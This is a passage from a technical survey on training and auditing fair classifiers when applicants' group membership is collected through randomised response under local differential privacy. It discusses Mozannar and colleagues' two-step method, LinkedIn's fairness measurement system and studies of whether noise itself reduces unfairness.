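The figures above are expected values, and actual reports will give different numbers. At $\epsilon = 1$, each person's coin toss contributes a standard deviation of 0.96 people to the recovered size of group 1. For 1,000 people, the combined standard deviation is 30. The noise would be just as large if group 1 had only 20 qualified members, because it comes from everyone's reports, including the majority's. The recovered size of such a small group could easily be negative.

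For the lender with 200 qualified people in group 1, randomisation alone gives the recovered gap a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. In the central model, the noise at the same $\epsilon$ moved the measured gap by about one point. The table shows how the standard error depends on $\epsilon$ in the running example.

| $\epsilon$ | Truthful reports | Gap between reported groups | Standard error of the recovered gap |
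|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.164 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.064 | 8.4 points |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.032 | 17 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.006 | 88 points |

More data help less with randomised response than in the central model. The error from randomised response shrinks with the square root of the number of people, while central noise in a rate shrinks in proportion to the number. To cut the error from 8.4 points to one, the lender would need about 71,000 qualified applicants instead of 1,000. With that many, the central noise would be under 0.02 points.

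The comparison with sampling error is less discouraging. Sampling error is 3.7 points for this lender even with true attributes, and it shrinks at the same rate as the error with randomised attributes, so at $\epsilon = 1$ the lender always needs about six times as many people as it would with true attributes. Mozannar and colleagues similarly describe the effect as a smaller effective number of samples. A large online lender could probably find six times as many people, but at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it would need about 550 times as many.

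### Fair by report and fair by group

Mozannar and colleagues prove that a classifier that does not use $Z$ is exactly fair across reported groups if and only if it is exactly fair across true groups. Their Proposition 1 covers equalized odds, demographic parity and several other definitions, and the general argument also applies to equal opportunity.

The proof uses the mixing equations. If the classifier does not look at $Z$, the true positive rate in a reported group is a weighted average of the rates in the true groups. When the true rates are all equal, so are their averages. The reverse holds because the mixing matrix is invertible and its rows add up to one, so only equal true rates can produce equal averages. With two groups the relation is simple enough to write down:

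$$\text{gap by } Z = \text{gap by } A \times \frac{(2\pi-1)\,s_0 s_1}{S_0 S_1},$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the true groups' shares of the qualified people and $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the reported groups' shares. The multiplier is positive, so either both gaps are zero or neither is.

The multiplier is also below 1, so approximate fairness does not carry over unchanged. In the running example it is 0.32. A lender that reduces the gap between reported groups to 0.02 may still have a true gap of 0.062, and to guarantee a true gap of 0.02 it would have to reduce the reported gap to 0.0064. Randomisation always makes the reported gap understate the true one, and the effect is larger when the groups differ in size. If the two groups were the same size, the multiplier at $\epsilon = 1$ would be 0.46.

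For more than two groups Mozannar and colleagues give only an upper limit on the true gap. It is the largest gap between reported groups multiplied by

$$5C\,\frac{\max_z \Pr[Z=z, Y=1]}{\min_a \Pr[A=a, Y=1]^2}.$$

For the 1,600 applicants in the running example, this factor is about 200, while the exact two-group formula gives 3.1. A lender with two groups should use the exact formula, and one with more groups would do better to invert the matrix than to rely on the limit.

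The proposition also describes the whole population. In a finite sample, even a perfectly fair classifier will show some gap between reported groups, so a lender that trains until the sample gap is zero may only have fitted the noise.

### What the estimator guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues bound the error of the recovered gap in their Lemma 1. Let $n$ be the number of records and $q_{\min}$ the share of the smallest cell. With probability at least $1-\beta$, provided that $n \ge 8\ln(8k/\beta)/q_{\min}$, the recovered gaps in true and false positive rates are all within

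$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16/\beta)}{2n}}\;\frac{4C^2}{q_{\min}^2}$$

of the true ones.

The factor $C$ appears twice because estimating a true positive rate requires two inversions, one to recover how many members of the group the lender approved and one to recover how many qualified members the group has. The proof multiplies the largest possible magnifications from the two inversions.

This bound is too pessimistic when there are plenty of data. The errors in the numerator and the denominator then add instead of multiplying, so at small $\epsilon$ the actual error grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, as the last two rows of the table above roughly show, while the bound grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. For the 1,600 applicants at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the bound is 27, even though no gap can exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 470 million records, whereas the standard errors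 suggest that about 21,000 applicants would be enough to estimate the true positive rate gap with that precision.

The appendix version of the lemma has an extra factor of $k$, which comes from correcting recovered rates that fall below 0 or above 1. This correction isn't needed for the gap itself. As written, it also seems mistaken, because it forces the groups' rates to add up to 1. For example, it would change true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.60 and 0.40. Limiting each rate to between 0 and 1 is simpler, never increases its error, and makes the extra factor unnecessary.

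### Step one: train on the reports

A lender could run only the learner and auditor game, with $Z$ in place of $A$. Mozannar and colleagues use this game as the first of two steps, following a scheme that Woodworth, Gunasekar, Ohannessian and Srebro devised in 2017 for data with true attributes. They split the records in half. On the first half, they run the game over group-blind classifiers and require the gaps between reported groups to stay within a small tolerance that shrinks as $n$ grows.

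The guaranteed limit on the resulting classifier's error does not depend on $\epsilon$. Let $Y^*$ be the most accurate classifier in the family that is exactly fair across the true groups. Lemma 2 states that, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Y) \le \mathrm{err}(Y^*) + 4\mathfrak{R}_{n/2} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8/\beta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_{n/2}$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit purely random labels on $n/2$ records. It typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Privacy does not enter because features and labels are exact, and because $Y^*$, being fair across true groups, is also fair across reported groups. The tolerance is wide enough to admit it, so the game finds something about as accurate.

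Fairness suffers instead. The same lemma limits the true gap to

$$\frac{5C}{q_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{2}{B} + 6\,\mathfrak{R}_{n q_{\min}/4} + 10\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(64k/\beta)}{n\,q_{\min}}}\right).$$

The terms in brackets describe how unfair the classifier may be across reported groups, and the factor in front converts this into unfairness across true groups. The bound $B$ is harmless here because, without added noise, making it large only increases computing time.

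The complexity term causes more trouble because a flexible family contains classifiers that look fair on the training records but are unfair on new ones, and $C$ magnifies that discrepancy. At very small $\epsilon$, nearly every classifier has almost equal rates across reported groups, so the constraint rules out very few of them. In an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, the step-one classifier's accuracy therefore began to fall only at larger $\epsilon$, where the constraint took effect.

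### Step two: correct the decisions in terms of the true groups

The second step takes the finished classifier and adjusts it on the other half of the records. There are only $2k$ numbers to choose, so there is little room for overfitting. As in the central model, they are probabilities in a linear program, but the lender can apply them only to the group a person reports. Let $p_{\hat y z}$ be the probability of approving someone who received decision $\hat y$ in step one and reports group $z$. A member of group $a$ with that decision then gets approved with probability

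$$\tilde p_{\hat y a} = \pi\,p_{\hat y a} + \bar\pi \sum_{z \ne a} p_{\hat y z}.$$

If $\hat T_a$ is the step-one classifier's true positive rate in group $a$, recovered by inversion, the rate after the correction is

$$\tilde R_a = \hat T_a\,\tilde p_{1a} + (1-\hat T_a)\,\tilde p_{0a}.$$

The equal-opportunity version of the program is

$$\min_p \sum_{\hat y,a}(\hat q_{\hat y a 0} - \hat q_{\hat y a 1})\,\tilde p_{\hat y a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde R_a - \tilde R_0| \le \tilde\alpha, \quad 0 \le p_{\hat y z} \le 1,$$

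where the $\hat q$ are recovered shares of the data by true group and $\tilde\alpha$ is a tolerance for the error in the recovered rates. Mozannar and colleagues have a second constraint for false positive rates, since they aim at equalized odds. Every quantity in the constraint refers to $A$, although the lender never observes it. Recovering $\hat T_a$ works only because the step-one classifier ignored $Z$.

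If the lender with 1,600 applicants has recovered all the rates perfectly, its best policy at $\epsilon = 1$ and zero tolerance is to approve 84% of the refused applicants who report group 1 and none of those who report group 0. Because the reported groups are randomised, this lottery reaches 61% of the refused members of group 1 and 23% of those in group 0. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.845. Accuracy is 72.2%, compared with 75% for the lender that could see the true groups.

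More data would not recover those 2.8 points. They are lost because the lender applies the correction using a noisy label, and this loss is separate from the loss from estimating the gap. The best accuracy is 74.7% at $\epsilon = 3$ and 68.3% at $\epsilon = 0.5$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the reports contain so little information about anyone that the lender cannot do better than approve everybody, which is right 62.5% of the time.

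### Why ordinary fairness post-processing fails on reported groups

A less careful lender might apply the 2016 method of Hardt, Price and Srebro to the reported groups as if they were the true groups. It would calculate rates of 0.783 and 0.719 and conclude that approving 23% of the refused applicants who report group 1 closes the gap. This equalises the rates across reported groups, but the rates across true groups become 0.812 and 0.667, leaving a gap of 0.146 that the lender would not detect.

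Proposition 1 does not help, because the adjusted classifier uses $Z$. Two people in the same true group can now be treated differently depending on their coin tosses, so the rate in a reported group is no longer an average of the rates in the true groups. Mozannar and colleagues construct a classifier that fully exploits this. Suppose the features reveal everyone's true group. In the running example, group 0 makes up 92% of those who report group 0 and 60% of those who report group 1. The classifier approves only members of group 0, with probability 0.55 if they report group 0 and 0.84 if they report group 1. It approves half of the qualified people in each reported group and so appears fair, but the true positive rate is 0.625 in group 0 and zero in group 1.

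### Asking for a report at decision time

The corrected classifier needs a randomised report from every new applicant as well as from the people in the training data. Applicants are better protected than under the central linear program, which needs their true group. Someone who applies repeatedly should give the same randomised answer every time, since ten fresh answers at $\epsilon = 1$ add up to $\epsilon = 10$ and would usually reveal the group.

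Randomisation does not remove the legal difficulty, because a lender that may not ask about race probably cannot ask for a randomised version of it either. Mozannar and colleagues set legal feasibility aside when they introduce the approach. The decision also still depends on a reported race, even if the report is often false.

Applicants also have reason to object, because two identical people can receive different decisions depending on a coin toss. In the example, an initially refused applicant has an 84% chance of approval after reporting group 1 and no chance after reporting group 0. Anyone who understands the rule has an incentive to skip the coin toss and report group 1. If many people do so, the assumed value of $\pi$ is wrong, and so is the correction based on it. A lender that cannot ask for reports at decision time has to stop after step one and accept its weaker fairness guarantee.

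### Theorem 1

The guarantee for the whole procedure is Theorem 1 of Mozannar and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\beta$ and enough records in every cell, the final classifier $\tilde Y$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(\tilde Y) \le \mathrm{err}(Y^*) + \frac{5C}{q_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{2}{B} + 10\,\mathfrak{R}_{n q_{\min}/4} + 18k\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(64k/\beta)}{n\,q_{\min}}}\right),$$

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(64/\beta)}{2n}}\;\frac{8kC^2}{q_{\min}^2}.$$

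The limit on the gap no longer depends on the complexity of the family or on $C$. A lender can train a flexible model in step one, and the fairness of the final decisions will depend only on how well it can recover a few rates in step two. The complexity and $C$ now appear in the limit on the error, because the proof converts the unfairness left over from step one into a loss of accuracy. It does this with a lemma from 2017, which states that making a classifier fair lowers its accuracy by at most the size of its gap.

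That lemma assumes the correction can use the true groups, and it does not seem to hold when the correction can use only the reports. Consider 1,000 applicants split equally between two groups, with half of each group qualified. The step-one classifier approves all the qualified people in group 0, 96% of those in group 1 and nobody else, so its error is 1% and its gap is 0.04. According to the lemma, an exactly fair correction should have an error of at most 5%. If the lender can use the true groups, it refuses 4% of the approved applicants in group 0, and the error is 2%. If it can use only reports at $\epsilon = 0.1$, it has to refuse 58% of the approved applicants who report group 0, and the error is 15%. At $\epsilon = 1$ the error would be 3%, so the problem arises only under strong privacy. An extra factor of about $C$ in the accuracy limit would probably repair the proof.

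The constants are as impractical as those for the private game. With two groups, a smallest cell of 12.5%, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the lender needs about nine billion records before the theorem limits the gap to 0.05. For the central linear program, 10,000 records with a smaller smallest cell were enough for a slack of 0.085. Much of the difference, but not all, comes from the proofs. The procedure also estimates its correction from only half of the records, which raises the lender's standard error in the running example from 8.4 points to about 12. On census income data, the second step reduced the gap that the first step left, but lowered accuracy somewhat.

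### Where epsilon enters

The two models distribute the cost of privacy differently. Leaving out the smallest cell, the price bound and logarithms, the privacy-dependent parts of the limits look like this:

| Method | Excess error | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| Central linear program | $1/(n\epsilon)$ | $1/(n\epsilon)$ |
| Central learner and auditor game | $1/\sqrt{n\epsilon}$ | $1/\sqrt{n\epsilon}$ |
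| Randomised reports, step one only | none | $C/\sqrt n$ |
| Randomised reports, both steps | $C/\sqrt n$ | $C^2/\sqrt n$ |

In the central model, $\epsilon$ appears in the limits on both accuracy and fairness, because the learner's choice of classifier is noisy too. With randomised reports, step one makes no noisy choices, so privacy weakens only its fairness guarantee. A developer who watches only the accuracy figures could easily miss this. Step two restores the fairness but lowers accuracy.

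Mozannar and colleagues state that both bounds for the central game are of order $1/\epsilon$, but Jagielski and colleagues' bounds grow only with $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. The central game therefore looks somewhat better under strong privacy than Mozannar and colleagues' comparison suggests. If a lender can find a trusted party to hold the attributes, the central model is almost always more accurate.

### Randomised response in production

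Later work, such as *P2NIA* (2025), has applied the same mechanism to auditing, and at least one large company, LinkedIn, now uses it to measure fairness in live products. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's system, which compares how well the company's AI systems serve members of different races and ethnicities in the United States. It measures disparities but does not train or correct classifiers.

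About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. The system applies randomised response to these answers with six categories and $\epsilon = 4.5$, which leaves 94.7% of them unchanged. For everyone else it estimates the probability of each category from the member's surname and location, using tables from the 2010 census. It then lowers any probability above 0.825, so that nobody can tell a survey answer from a confident estimate. Each member contributes to every group's average in proportion to these probabilities:

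$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i \Pr[R_i = j]\,v_i}{\sum_i \Pr[R_i = j]},$$

where $R_i$ is member $i$'s race or ethnicity and $v_i$ measures how the AI system performed for that member.

Encryption keeps the race probabilities, which the responsible-AI team holds, apart from the performance values, which the product team holds. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers so that they can match records without reading each other's lists. The product team also encrypts its performance values with a scheme that permits addition and multiplication by known numbers, so the responsible-AI team can compute the two sums in the formula without seeing any $v_i$. The responsible-AI team multiplies both sums by the same random number and sends them back, and the product team decrypts them and divides one by the other. The random number cancels, so the product team learns the group averages but not the sums.

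The randomised response protects against inferences someone might draw by comparing the results of many runs, which encryption cannot prevent. Osoba and colleagues concede that $\epsilon = 4.5$ is a weak guarantee on its own, since one person's answer can make a report up to 90 times as likely. To compensate, they rely on the encryption, the prompt deletion of individual records and rules against measurements on very small populations. The guarantee may weaken further over time. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, explain that LinkedIn rejected an earlier design partly because it would have stored a table of deliberately falsified races. If every run therefore draws fresh noise instead of reusing stored answers, the $\epsilon$ values add up.

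LinkedIn also randomises the answers itself, after members have submitted them. Osoba and colleagues call this local differential privacy, and the formula is the same. But members still have to trust LinkedIn with their true answers, which they would not have to do in Mozannar and colleagues' scheme.

The accuracy that Osoba and colleagues report is for the encrypted arithmetic. They generated 40,000 synthetic queries with known differences between adjacent ranks and ran them through the full system, which reproduced every difference to within 0.0003. This shows that encryption does not distort the result, but the test did not measure how well surnames and locations identify race. They describe surnames and locations as informative but imperfect indicators of race for LinkedIn's members.

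On live products, the system found no statistically significant racial disparity in a model that ranks members or in one that recommends items to them. These findings need some caution because the confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates. Osoba and colleagues also note that members whose surname and location fit several groups bias measured disparities towards zero. Randomising the answers has the same effect, since the published protocol has no step that inverts the noise. At $\epsilon = 4.5$ this hardly matters for large groups, but if a category made up 1% of the respondents, slightly more than half of the randomised answers in that category would come from people in other categories.

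## Whether randomising the attribute itself makes a classifier fairer

The two-step learner corrects for the noise in people's reports, but some researchers argue that the noise itself is useful. They say that a lender who trains an ordinary classifier on randomised attributes, with no fairness constraint and no correction for the noise, gets a fairer classifier than one trained on the true attributes.

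Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, tested how randomising attributes affects fairness on three data sets. In one of them, Adult, the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $26,000. They randomised gender, race, native country and age in the training records, trained a model built from decision trees, and compared its decisions for men and women on test records with the true attributes. When the training records also had the true attributes, the rate of positive predictions was 0.37 higher for men. With randomised training records at $\epsilon = 0.25$, the difference was about 0.34, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The gap in true positive rates also narrowed. The main exception was in data on public health insurance in Texas, where the difference in accuracy between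 people with and without a disability grew from 17 to 30 percentage points.

At $\epsilon = 0.25$, dividing the budget equally among four attributes leaves 0.0625 for each, so only 51.6% of people report their true gender. Arcolezi and colleagues prefer to give more of the budget to attributes with more possible values. Gender then gets 2/122 of the total, and even at a total $\epsilon$ of 50 only 69% of the reports are true. The experiment therefore nearly deletes gender, yet at $\epsilon = 0.25$ more than nine tenths of the difference in positive predictions remains. The rest of the record, such as occupation and marital status, must account for this remaining difference.

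### Why a model relies less on a noisy attribute

Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, explain the effect with a simple model of training. The classifier decides each case by majority vote among the training records with the same features and the same group. Let $\Delta_a^x$ be the number of qualified people minus the number of unqualified people among those with features $x$ in group $a$. The classifier approves if this number is zero or more. Randomised response with two groups changes it, on average, to

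$$\tilde\Delta_a^x = \pi\,\Delta_a^x + \bar\pi\,\Delta_{a'}^x,$$

where $a'$ is the other group. Each group's decision now depends on a weighted vote of both groups.

Suppose that among applicants with a middling credit score, 300 in group 0 would repay and 200 would default, while in group 1, 90 would repay and 100 would default. A model trained on the true groups approves these applicants in group 0 and refuses them in group 1. If the group attribute is randomised at $\epsilon = 1$, the expected number of repayers minus defaulters recorded in group 1 rises from −10 to about +20, so the model approves both groups. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, this expected difference becomes the same for both groups, and the lender gets the same classifier as if it had deleted the attribute. Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues prove that, for people with the same features, the noise can leave a difference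 in treatment unchanged or remove it, but cannot create one.

In this set-up the finished model takes the applicant's true group as an input, so each new applicant has to disclose it.

### What the formal study proves for equal opportunity

Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues also state a theorem about equal opportunity: randomising the attribute never widens the true positive rate gap and never reverses its direction. They assume that the labels are reliable, by which they mean that people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified in either group:

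$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid X=x, A=1] = \Pr[Y=1 \mid X=x, A=0].$$

The theorem is true under this assumption but has no practical consequence. If people with the same features repay at the same rate in both groups, the majority vote is the same in both groups, so the model's predictions don't depend on the attribute, with or without noise. Adding noise therefore leaves the gap unchanged, and the gap can still be large because qualified people in the two groups may have different features.

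The proof actually uses a different condition, that the features of qualified people have the same distribution in both groups. A synthetic data set that Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues offer as an example of reliable labels meets this condition but violates the first. At one feature value, everyone in group 1 is qualified, but only 36% of group 0 is. Under the majority rule, the true positive rate gap is 0.37 with true attributes and stays there until $\epsilon$ falls below about 0.34. It then drops to 0.19, and disappears when $\epsilon$ falls below about 0.22.

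The theorem's conclusion follows from the second condition if the model also never favours different groups at different feature values. But under the second condition, every group-blind classifier satisfies equal opportunity exactly, so the lender could have deleted the attribute instead of randomising it. In the running example, the group-blind classifier has a gap of 0.20, so the second condition fails.

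If the condition does not hold, noise can reverse the gap. In another synthetic data set, the approval rate was 0.39 higher in group 1 before randomisation and 0.46 higher in group 0 after it. Its frequencies imply that the gap in true positive rates also reversed, but shrank from 0.72 to 0.13.

On real data, Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues found that differences in approval rates between groups usually fell. The difference fell from 0.21 to 0.15 on COMPAS, a set of risk scores for criminal defendants, and from 0.13 to 0.09 on LSAC, a set of bar exam results. Results on German credit data were unstable. A smaller gap did not always help the disadvantaged group. It did on Adult, where women's true positive rate rose from 0.96 to 0.99 and men's stayed the same. On COMPAS, where the favourable outcome is a low risk score, the true positive rate for Black defendants did not change and the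 rate for other defendants fell.

### The mechanism that minimises data unfairness

If noise makes a classifier fairer, some kinds of noise may do so better than others. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh look for the best kind in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*. They start from a measure of unfairness in the training data, the largest difference between groups in the share of people with a positive label:

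$$\Delta'(D) = \max_{a,a'}\big|\Pr[Y=1 \mid A=a] - \Pr[Y=1 \mid A=a']\big|.$$

In the running example, 800 of the 1,200 applicants in group 0 would repay, as would 200 of the 400 in group 1. The data unfairness is the difference between these two repayment rates, 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167.

After randomisation they compute the same measure with the reported group $Z$ in place of $A$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that members of groups 0 and 1 report truthfully, $s_0$ and $s_1$ the true groups' shares of all applicants, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ the reported groups' shares. Then

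$$\Delta'(\text{reports}) = \Delta'(D)\,\frac{s_0 s_1\,(p+q-1)}{S_0 S_1}.$$

This has the same form as the formula for the understated gap between reported groups.

The measure reaches its minimum of zero when everyone reports at random. Such reports are useless, so Ghoukasian and Asoodeh consider only mechanisms whose privacy level is exactly $\epsilon$. With two groups, the best of these has members of the larger group give each answer with probability 1/2 and members of the smaller group report truthfully with probability $1 - e^{-\epsilon}/2$.

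This meets the privacy bound. Members of the larger group report that group with probability $1/2$, and members of the smaller group report the larger group with probability $e^{-\epsilon}/2$, so the ratio is exactly $e^{\epsilon}$. For a report of the smaller group, the ratio is $2 - e^{-\epsilon}$, which never exceeds $e^{\epsilon}$.

| Mechanism | Truthful in group 0 | Truthful in group 1 | Data unfairness |
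|---|---|---|---|
| True attributes | 100% | 100% | 0.167 |
| Randomised response, $\epsilon = 1$ | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.061 |
| Optimal mechanism, $\epsilon = 1$ | 50% | 81.6% | 0.041 |
| Randomised response, $\epsilon = 0.65$ | 65.8% | 65.8% | 0.041 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The optimal mechanism's advantage depends on fixing the privacy level. In the fourth row, ordinary randomised response achieves the same data unfairness and gives people stronger privacy. It can always do this at some smaller $\epsilon$, because its data unfairness falls continuously to zero as $\epsilon$ does. At a given $\epsilon$, the optimal mechanism achieves lower data unfairness by adding more noise than the privacy guarantee requires.

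There is no such formula for more than two groups. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh find the reporting probabilities numerically. They also require that a true report be at least as likely as any particular false one, and that the overall share of false reports stay below a chosen limit.

### How the optimal mechanism performed

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh first compared their optimal mechanism with randomised response on Adult and LSAC, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained tree-based models on 80% of the records and averaged 20 runs. Accuracy was about the same under both mechanisms and close to that of the non-private model. The optimal mechanism gave smaller gaps in demographic parity and true positive rate, especially at large $\epsilon$. It nearly halved both gaps on LSAC, and the improvement on Adult was at least 2%. The advantage at large $\epsilon$ is expected from the design, because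 randomised response then hardly changes the data, while the larger group still reports at random under the optimal mechanism. With five or ten groups, the two did about equally well at small $\epsilon$, and the optimal mechanism did better at large $\epsilon$.

They then compared it with two fairness methods that use the true attributes and provide no privacy. FairProjection adjusts a trained model's predictions to meet a chosen fairness target. FairBalance weights the training records so that positive and negative labels balance within each group. They ran the optimal mechanism at $\epsilon = 1$, and all figures are percentages averaged over 30 runs. The last column averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

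| Data | Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True positive rate gap | Mean equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FairProjection | 86.1 | 11.5 | – | 6.7 |
| Adult | Optimal mechanism | 86.1 | 11.0 | – | 5.8 |
| COMPAS | FairProjection | 68.1 | 26.8 | – | 22.3 |
| COMPAS | Optimal mechanism | 68.1 | 24.3 | – | 20.2 |
| Bank | FairBalance | 84.5 | – | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Bank | Optimal mechanism | 90.1 | – | 3.7 | 2.7 |
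| Student grades | FairBalance | 91.7 | – | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Student grades | Optimal mechanism | 91.6 | – | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| German credit | FairBalance | 70.4 | – | 19.7 | 17.2 |
| German credit | Optimal mechanism | 76.3 | – | 19.7 | 20.6 |

The clearest gain in equal opportunity is on Bank, which records whether customers took up a term deposit and has age as the protected attribute. On German credit, the true positive rate gap is the same for both methods, and the optimal mechanism has a larger mean equalized odds gap, though the confidence intervals overlap. The optimal mechanism also looks slightly worse by that measure on Bank, but FairBalance's true positive rate gap and mean gap there cannot both be right under the paper's definitions. If the true positive rate gap is 8.6 points, the mean gap must be at least 4.3 points, but the paper's table lists 2.3.

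The comparison matches FairProjection and the optimal mechanism on accuracy. A lender who wanted a smaller gap could set a stricter target for FairProjection and accept lower accuracy. The optimal mechanism has no such setting, and on COMPAS it leaves a demographic parity gap of 24 points.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also replaced randomised response with their mechanism in the two-step learner of Mozannar and colleagues. On LSAC, accuracy was similar and the equalized odds gap was smaller at most values of $\epsilon$. On Adult, the gap was smaller at large $\epsilon$, but at small $\epsilon$ the classifier was more accurate and less fair. The second step recovers the true rates by dividing by $p+q-1$, which at $\epsilon = 1$ is 0.46 with randomised response and 0.32 with the optimal mechanism. The recovered rates should therefore be about 1.4 times as noisy with the optimal mechanism. That would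 fit the worse fairness at small $\epsilon$, but it doesn't explain the better fairness at large $\epsilon$.

### Why lower data unfairness does not secure equal opportunity

Data unfairness after randomisation is measured between reported groups, and mixing two groups brings their averages closer together regardless of what happens to their members. At $\epsilon = 1$, the optimal mechanism leads about 926 of the lender's 1,600 applicants to report group 1, and 65% of those belong to group 0. The share of people who would repay then differs by 0.041 between the reported groups, but still by 0.167 between the true groups.

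Ghoukasian and Asoodeh connect data unfairness to classifiers with a theorem about demographic parity. It covers classifiers that approve as many people as are qualified and that cannot become more accurate without a larger parity gap, or reduce the gap without losing accuracy. For these classifiers,

$$\text{error} = 2 s_0 s_1\,\big(\Delta'(D) - \text{demographic parity gap}\big).$$

If two data sets have the same group shares and the classifiers trained on them are equally accurate, the data set with less data unfairness must produce the classifier with the smaller parity gap.

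Randomisation does not meet these conditions. It changes the group shares (in the example, group 1's share rises from 25% to 58%), and nothing ensures that accuracy stays equal. The theorem also concerns the parity gap on the training data, which compares people by their reported group when that data is randomised.

A version for the true groups would also not settle the question for equal opportunity. In the earlier lender example, half the applicants in each group would repay, so the data unfairness is zero, but approving the high scorers gives true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups, however unfair the data are by this measure.

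The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Arcolezi and colleagues tested on records with unrandomised attributes. So did Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues, and so did Ghoukasian and Asoodeh in their comparison with randomised response. The smaller gaps in these tests are therefore not an effect of dilution. (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh do not say whether the attributes were unrandomised in their tests against FairProjection and FairBalance, but they define the gaps by the true attribute.) The experiments lack a comparison with a model trained without the protected attribute, which would protect the attribute completely and would not require applicants to disclose it. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much randomising the attribute adds over deleting it.

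### When noise changes nothing or widens the gap

Randomising the attribute does not change the decisions of a group-blind model, because training never uses the attribute column. The lender in the running example trained its base classifier on features and labels alone, so its gap is 0.20 at every $\epsilon$. A lender that is not allowed to use race in its decisions gets no benefit from this method.

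Randomising the group attribute should have little effect on a group-aware model if other features reveal the group, because the model can learn the same pattern from them. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, therefore randomised several sensitive attributes together. In one experiment, randomising only the protected attribute reduced the difference in approval rates from 0.23 to 0.15, and randomising all the sensitive attributes reduced it to zero. A zero gap needs checking against accuracy, since a model that has lost its useful features may give nearly everyone the same decision. Makhlouf and colleagues also found that noise could increase disparity when the original model was already nearly fair, as on one version of the Adult dataset, where a small gap in false positive rates grew.

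A lender could instead randomise the attribute when it makes a decision. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, did this for a robot that used a language model to decide which of two employees should receive a document. The model consistently chose a 55-year-old American woman over a 25-year-old Asian man, but the choices became more even as $\epsilon$ fell. Randomising at this point guarantees that two people who differ only in the protected attribute have chances of approval within a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$ of each other. But Liu and colleagues assume that the other features are independent of the attribute, and the guarantee does not limit the true positive rate gap when qualified people in the two groups have different features.

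Noise in training can also remove a use of the attribute that helps the smaller group. Suppose a lender has 800 qualified applicants in group 0 and 200 in group 1, and high scorers in both groups usually repay. The low scorers are as follows:

| Group | Low scorers who would repay | Low scorers who would default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 200 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 |

A low score predicts default less strongly in group 1 than in group 0. Under the majority rule, a model trained on the true groups approves all of group 1 and only the high scorers in group 0. The true positive rates are 0.95 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, a gap of 0.05. With randomised response at any $\epsilon$ below about 2.08, group 0's low-scoring defaulters outweigh the small majority of good payers among group 1's low scorers, so the model refuses every low scorer. Group 1's true positive rate falls to 0.60 and the gap widens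 to 0.35. The optimal mechanism produces the same gap at every $\epsilon$ because half of group 0 always reports group 1.

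## When some people never report their group

The methods described so far need a group for every record, whether true or randomised. Voluntary surveys rarely provide this, as LinkedIn's experience shows. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 14% for teenagers who share their complete profile on Meta. A lender could discard applicants who did not report a group, but their features and repayment records still help to predict repayment.

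### Learning from everyone, auditing those who answered

Mozannar and colleagues adapt the learner and auditor game to this case. The learner's error rate covers all records, while the auditor measures true positive rates only among people who reported a group. If $g$ is the gap $\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1$ among those reporters, the learner pays

$$L = \mathrm{err}_{\text{all}}(Q) + \lambda_0(g - \gamma) + \lambda_1(-g - \gamma).$$

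Suppose a fifth of the 1,600 applicants in the running example report their group, at the same rate across groups and labels. That leaves 160 qualified reporters in group 0 and 40 in group 1. At $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0$, refusing a qualified reporter counts as five mistakes in group 1 and none in group 0, while refusing a qualified applicant who didn't report counts as one. If everyone had reported, refusing a qualified applicant would count as 1.8 mistakes in group 1 and 0.8 in group 0. The average weight in each group is the same in both cases, but with partial reporting the fairness adjustment applies only to the fifth who reported. A flexible classifier can satisfy the auditor by specifically approving the 40 qualified reporters in group 1, which does nothing for the rest of the group.

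Lemma 3 of Mozannar and colleagues expresses this in two limits. Let $n$ be the number of records and $n_\ell$ the number with a reported group. If people stay silent at random and $n_\ell \ge 8\ln(4k/\beta)/q_{\min}$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Y) \le \mathrm{err}(Y^*) + 4\mathfrak{R}_n + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\beta)}{n}},$$

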